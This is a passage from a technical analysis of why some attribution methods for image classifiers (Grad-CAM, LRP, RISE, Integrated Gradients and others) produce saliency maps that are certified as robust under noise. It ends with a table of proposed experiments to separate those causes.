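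Max-pooling is a better explanation for VGG-11, where a max-pooling layer follows the last convolution and passes the gradient to only one cell in each block of four. At least 147 of the 196 cells therefore have a gradient of zero, which would make the map look like a grid. But the largest cell in a block can change with the noise, and the fully connected layers give each location its own weights, so max-pooling alone doesn't explain a constant map. If the maps on VGG-11 were also very stable, the many tied zeros may have contributed to that stability.

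ViT-B/16 is a useful test of the derivation because it takes the class score from the class token, not from an average over patches, so the gradient should vary between locations and images. As expected, gradient-based methods certified little at both layers of this model.

### Five methods, almost one map

Other methods also become nearly identical at this layer. In a ResNet, Input × Gradient gives Σₖ wₖAᵏᵤᵥ/49, which is CAM divided by 49. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores, because the gradient is constant along the path. If LRP uses the ε-rule in the linear layer and proportional shares in the averaging layer, it multiplies these scores by a common factor. Grad-CAM is the same map with its negative scores set to zero.

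This agrees with Rao and colleagues, who found that Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient localised about as well as Grad-CAM at the final layer. They also point out that other researchers had already proposed Input × Gradient at this layer under the name DetGrad-CAM.

It is harder to reconcile with the certification study, where activation methods had a higher %certified than Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP as the radius grew. Grad-CAM removes negative scores, which could explain its difference. All the negative locations become zero, and if tied pixels count as unimportant, they stay unimportant however much their original scores fluctuate. CAM keeps its negative scores, so it should have the same %certified as Input × Gradient. If it really does better, the cause is probably in the implementation, such as the baseline or how the code combines feature maps.

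At the final layer of a ResNet, then, differences between these methods reveal little about the ideas behind them.

### Coarse maps

A final-layer map has only 49 independent scores. Each summarises a large part of the image, and averaging over many pixels removes much of the noise. Suppose a pixel's average score over the noisy copies is above the threshold by a tenth of the score's standard deviation. The pixel then ranks as important on 54% of copies and has no chance of being certified. If all 1,024 pixels in a 32 by 32 block have this margin and their noise is independent, the standard deviation of their mean is 32 times smaller, so the block ranks as important on 99.9% of copies.

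Real pixel scores are not independent, so the gain is smaller in practice. A final-layer map also differs from a blurred input-layer map because it leaves out most of the network. In a ResNet, the part from the final features to the class score is linear, so the gradient there can't jump as it does at a ReLU. Anani and colleagues mention both the coarseness of the maps and the robustness of high-level features as causes, but moving to the final layer changes both at once.

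Occlusion certifies few pixels at the input layer, where it averages over 729 window positions, but many at the final layer, where it has only four. More measurements therefore don't guarantee a steadier map.

Rao and colleagues came closest to testing coarseness separately, by blurring input-layer maps with a Gaussian filter, which leaves the explained part of the network unchanged. On VGG-11, blurring improved the localisation of Integrated Gradients. It also raised the rank correlation between that method's localisation scores and those of Grad-CAM at the final layer from 0.34 to 0.80, so the two methods became more similar in which grids they localised well. Part of the localisation advantage of final-layer maps therefore comes from coarseness alone. Nobody in these studies certified the blurred maps, so it remains a conjecture that coarseness also accounts for part of the robustness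 advantage.

The test could also be more lenient for coarse maps. A user who certified the 49 cells before enlarging them would run 49 tests instead of 50,176, so with the Bonferroni correction each cell would need 92 votes out of 100 instead of 96.

### Random masks and fixed windows

RISE certifies far more than Occlusion at the input layer, and Anani and colleagues take this as evidence for random over deterministic masking. A plausible reason is that RISE averages more masked predictions for each pixel. Four Occlusion windows cover a typical pixel, while about 600 of RISE's 6,000 masks leave it visible. If the noise changes each masked prediction independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average has a standard deviation of 0.025 for Occlusion and 0.002 for RISE. A pixel 0.01 above the threshold would then rank as important on 66% of noisy copies with Occlusion and on practically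 all of them with RISE.

This calculation favours RISE too much, since all the masks for one copy share the same image noise. The comparison also changes several things besides randomness:

| | Occlusion | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one masked unit | 16 pixels | about 37 pixels |
| Share of the image hidden at a time | 0.5% | about 90% |
| Edges | sharp | smooth |
| Network runs per map | 730 | 6,000 |

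RISE maps are therefore coarse even at the input layer, and coarseness could explain much of their stability.

RISE can also appear stable merely because of chance patterns in its masks. Its formula divides every pixel's total by 600, the expected number of masks that show the pixel, rather than by the actual number. The actual number varies from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of up to 23, or about 4%. If the network gave the same class score to every masked image, the RISE map would show only which pixels the masks happened to reveal more often. If the user also applied the same 6,000 masks to all 100 noisy copies, this pattern would be the same each time, and nearly every pixel would pass certification.

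Anani and colleagues write that they generated 6,000 masks per layer, which suggests a fixed set. The pattern of mask counts can't be the whole explanation, because on its own it would localise at chance level, and RISE localises well. A pixel that raises the average class score by a fifth stands out against variation of 4%. In the background, where true differences are smaller, the pattern could decide many votes. This matters most at K = 50, where the threshold is likely to fall among background pixels. Dividing each pixel's score by its actual visibility would remove the problem.

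### Multiplying by the input

The unstable gradient is enough to make a map fail, since Gradient and Guided Backpropagation do not multiply by the input and still certify almost nothing at this layer. Reliance on input magnitude therefore can't be the main cause of the near-zero %certified of most backpropagation methods, although Anani and colleagues give that explanation, with Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients as examples.

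Multiplying the gradient by the input can make attribution scores less stable under noise. ImageNet classifiers usually subtract a mean colour from the input, so the input factor in Input × Gradient is positive for values above the mean and negative for values below it. With σ = 0.15, a colour value 0.05 above the mean falls below it on 37% of noisy copies, and its score changes sign even if the gradient stays the same. To keep its sign on 95% of copies, the value must be at least 0.25 from the mean, or 63 levels on the 0–255 scale.

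Suppose that the gradient keeps its usual sign with probability q and the input with probability r, independently. The product keeps its usual sign if both do or if both flip:

qr + (1 − q)(1 − r).

When q and r are between one half and 1, this probability is smaller than either. For q = r = 0.98, it is 0.961. If important and unimportant pixels differ by sign, as they roughly do at K = 50, a pixel with a probability of 0.98 passes certification 95% of the time, and one with 0.961 passes 64% of the time. The example pictures fit this calculation. Some pixels were certified as important for Gradient and Guided Backpropagation, while certification abstained on almost all of the top pixels for Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients.

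The order can reverse under small attacks. Wang and Kong attacked maps of CIFAR-10 photographs on an ordinary ResNet-18. The top-k overlap between the maps before and after the attack was 0.47 for Integrated Gradients and 0.34 for the plain gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues also found Integrated Gradients the most resistant of the three methods they tested. A small attack hardly changes the image, so the input factor stays almost constant, which may keep the map stable. The noise used for certification is large enough to make that factor unreliable. Integrated Gradients also averages the gradient along a path, which may help too, so these attacks don't isolate the effect of multiplication.

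Activation methods have a related problem at the input layer. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole image by three numbers, one for each colour. If noise reverses the sign of these weights on 30% of copies, bright and dark pixels swap ranks on those copies. A bright pixel then ranks as important on 70% of copies and a dark one on 30%, so neither can reach 96 votes out of 100. This would explain why these methods abstain on almost the whole image. Anani and colleagues instead attribute this to the methods relying on activations from the final layers, which is true of their usual form but not of the input-layer version.

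### Positive-only rules

LRP is the exception among the backpropagation methods at the input layer. The likely reason is the z⁺-rule, which Anani and colleagues use in every convolutional layer except the first. Under this rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in non-negative shares that add up to 1, so a disturbance in a higher layer's relevance cannot grow in total size as it passes to lower layers, and it usually shrinks.

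Suppose every layer of a network has two units. The first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second. The second unit passes 40% to the first unit below and 60% to the second. In the two opposite starting cases, all the relevance is on either the first unit or the second.

| Layers passed | First unit's share, case 1 | First unit's share, case 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
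| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.610 | 0.520 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.572 | 0.570 | 0.002 |

Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.3, so if noise moves relevance from one unit to the other at the top, the map at the bottom barely changes. With signed contributions, the shares can be 150% and −50% for the first unit, and −50% and 150% for the second. Each unit's shares still add up to 100%, but each layer now doubles the difference.

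The same arithmetic leads to the main objection to LRP. If the two cases at the top stand for two classes, the map at the bottom is almost the same for both. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix, which turns every input into a multiple of the same vector. Later layers can then only rescale the map, even though they decide which class the network predicts.

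To measure this in real networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, propagated both back to the early layers and computed the cosine between the results. They used 200 images with five random vectors each. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the cosine reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the methods with modified backward rules, including Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺-rule. On a small six-layer network, the median cosine for the z⁺-rule was above 0.999999. In a photograph with a cat and a dog, the z⁺-rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

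An ablation by Sixt and colleagues links convergence to the absence of negative relevance. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, converged only when they separated the two. LRP variants with enough negative relevance avoided convergence but gave noisier maps. This is what we would expect if positive-only rules gain stability by losing information about later layers, although Sixt and colleagues judged the noise by eye and did not certify the maps.

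Anani and colleagues use the ε-rule in the fully connected layers, which keeps negative contributions. Sixt and colleagues tested similar combinations of rules. With these, randomising the later layers of VGG-16 changed the maps, but mainly the brightness of whole regions. The fully connected layers could not make the map highlight different details within a region. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the combination did not solve the problem of maps being insensitive to the later layers.

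LRP's near-perfect localisation in the certification study shows that its maps did contain information about the class. The two findings are compatible if the last layers determine which region gets relevance and the z⁺-rule produces the details within it regardless of class. GridPG tests only whether the relevance falls in the correct quarter of the image. LRP's fine details, such as the fish's eye marked at K = 5, could be stable because they hardly depend on the class. Certifying maps of the same photograph for two different classes would show whether these details depend on the class.

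Binder and colleagues argue that maps should partly survive randomisation, but this concern remains because comparing two classes leaves the trained network intact.

Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM also use only positive weights, and certify more than the other activation methods. Suppose a location has 512 feature values, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The class weights are +1 for 272 of them and −1 for the other 240. At a second location, all the means are 20% higher.

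| Weights | Difference in the two totals | Its standard deviation | Copies on which the second location ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive and negative | 6.4 | 16 | 66% |
| positive only | 54.4 | 11.7 | practically all |

The positive-only total is steady because it mostly measures overall activity at a location, so it is less informative about the class. Both methods localised worse than chance at larger radii, while CAM and Grad-CAM did not. This result is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it.

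A method can lose information about later layers and still be unstable. Guided Backpropagation's maps converge in Sixt and colleagues' test, but almost none of their pixels are certified at the input layer. The method removes negative gradients at the ReLUs but still multiplies by negative weights, and its results are not shares that add up to 1. LRP's stability probably depends on using such shares as well as on leaving out negative contributions.

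### Architecture

At the input layer, backpropagation and perturbation methods localised well on every network except VGG-11. Anani and colleagues suggest that VGG-11's lack of skip connections impedes the flow of gradients to the input. But a uniformly weaker gradient gives the same ranking of pixels, and perturbation methods do not use gradients.

Unlike the ResNets, VGG-11 has no batch normalisation, and it may be less robust to the strong noise, which would affect every method. Its classification head could also matter. The standard VGG-11 shrinks its feature maps to a fixed 7 by 7 grid before the fully connected layers, so in a picture twice as wide as usual, each photograph reaches these layers as a small object in one corner. Rao and colleagues' networks instead classify the feature maps point by point and average the results. Anani and colleagues don't say how their VGG-11 handles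 the larger pictures.

Batch normalisation is the one architectural feature that Rao and colleagues tested separately. Blurring Input × Gradient maps improved localisation on VGG-11, but not on ResNet-18 or on a VGG-11 with batch normalisation. Their explanation is that batch normalisation centres the next layer's inputs around zero. This makes the sign of each input, and so of its contribution, close to random, and the network's biases carry the information about which contributions count for the class. Integrated Gradients improved with blurring on both VGG-11 and ResNet-18, so a network's architecture can change which methods work well on it.

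Activation methods certified much less at the final layer of ViT-B/16 than at the final layer of convolutional networks. Anani and colleagues think this is because patch tokens lack the spatial structure of convolutional features. That is possible, since attention mixes information from all patches. Both advantages of the final layer are also weaker on ViT-B/16, because the map has 196 cells instead of 49 and the network after the tokens may not be linear.

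Given the low %certified, the tokens used for Grad-CAM probably came from before the last attention layer. After that layer, the gradients of the patch tokens are zero, so Grad-CAM would give every pixel a score of zero. If the code counted these ties as unimportant, the whole map would be certified.

RISE needs no gradients or feature weights, and its %certified stayed high on ViT-B/16. Its result is therefore easier to compare across architectures than those of the activation methods, but it doesn't show which of RISE's design features accounts for the high %certified.

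### Training

Anani and colleagues did not vary the networks' training, but other studies suggest that training can change a map's stability more than the choice of attribution method does. These studies reach different conclusions about whether training a network to keep its labels under attack is enough to make its maps stable.

Levine and colleagues attacked the attribution maps of a small network for handwritten digits. In the ordinary network, 57.3% of the pixels ranked in the top quarter remained there after the attack. The figure was 58.5% with adversarial training for classification and above 80% with training aimed at the maps.

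Wang and Kong found that both kinds of training had a large effect in their CIFAR-10 experiments. The table gives the top-k overlap after an attack. TRADES is adversarial training for classification. IG-NORM penalises the distance between the maps of an image and its attacked copy, and IGR penalises the angle between them.

| Map | Ordinary training | TRADES | IG-NORM | IGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
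| Gradient | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Gradient, averaged over nearby images | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients, averaged | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

Training for classification alone achieved about three fifths of the plain gradient's gain from 0.34 to 0.84. With IGR, the choice between the four maps hardly mattered. Averaging helped the ordinary network a little and slightly reduced the overlap for TRADES and IG-NORM. However, the noise was tiny, equivalent to a σ of about 0.009.

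The size of the attack may explain the disagreement. Levine and colleagues allowed a change with an l2 norm of 10, while a typical handwritten digit with pixel values from 0 to 1 has a norm of only about 9. Even if the unit is the standard deviation of the pixel values, as in their other experiments, the change is about 3. Adversarial training may not protect a map against changes that large. The studies also differ in dataset and network. Mehrpanah and colleagues' recent results for adversarial training on a subset of ImageNet are closer to Wang and Kong's.

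Training can also change how the methods rank for robustness, as Kiourti and colleagues found with the older sensitivity measure. On chest X-rays, Guided Backpropagation was the third most robust method for a network with 94.5% accuracy and the least robust for one with 76.5%.

None of these experiments measured %certified. The most obvious way to raise it is to train the network on noisy images, as Fischer and colleagues did for segmentation, because the certificate uses noisy copies of the image. More stable votes would not prove that the map had become more faithful, because training produces a different network with its own basis for its predictions.

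### Experiments that would separate the features

Most of the experiments in the table need only small changes to the certification code.

| Feature | Evidence so far | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gradient | derived for ResNets; the role of rounding is a conjecture | Treat differences below one part in a million as ties, and make tied pixels abstain. %certified for Gradient at the final layer should fall from near 100% to zero. |
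| Coarse maps | tested for localisation, conjectured for robustness | Average input-layer maps over 32 by 32 blocks, certify them, and compare them with final-layer maps of the same size. |
| Random masks | conjectured | Give RISE and Occlusion the same mask size, hidden area and number of runs. Then certify RISE with fixed masks and with new masks for each copy. |
| Multiplication by the input | derived for a simplified case | Multiply each noisy gradient by the original image instead of the noisy one. Any gain in %certified comes from removing the noise in the input factor. |
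| Positive-only rules | loss of information proved and tested; effect on %certified conjectured | Raise γ in the γ-rule from 0, which moves LRP gradually towards the z⁺-rule. Record %certified and the overlap between certified maps for two classes. |
| Skip connections | conjectured | Train the same ResNet with and without them, and report accuracy on noisy images alongside the maps. |
| Patch tokens | conjectured | Use a vision transformer that averages its patch tokens before a linear classifier. Gradient should then become constant at the last tokens and certify almost everything. |
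| Training | tested against attacks, not with certificates | Certify one architecture after ordinary, noisy, adversarial and map-based training. |
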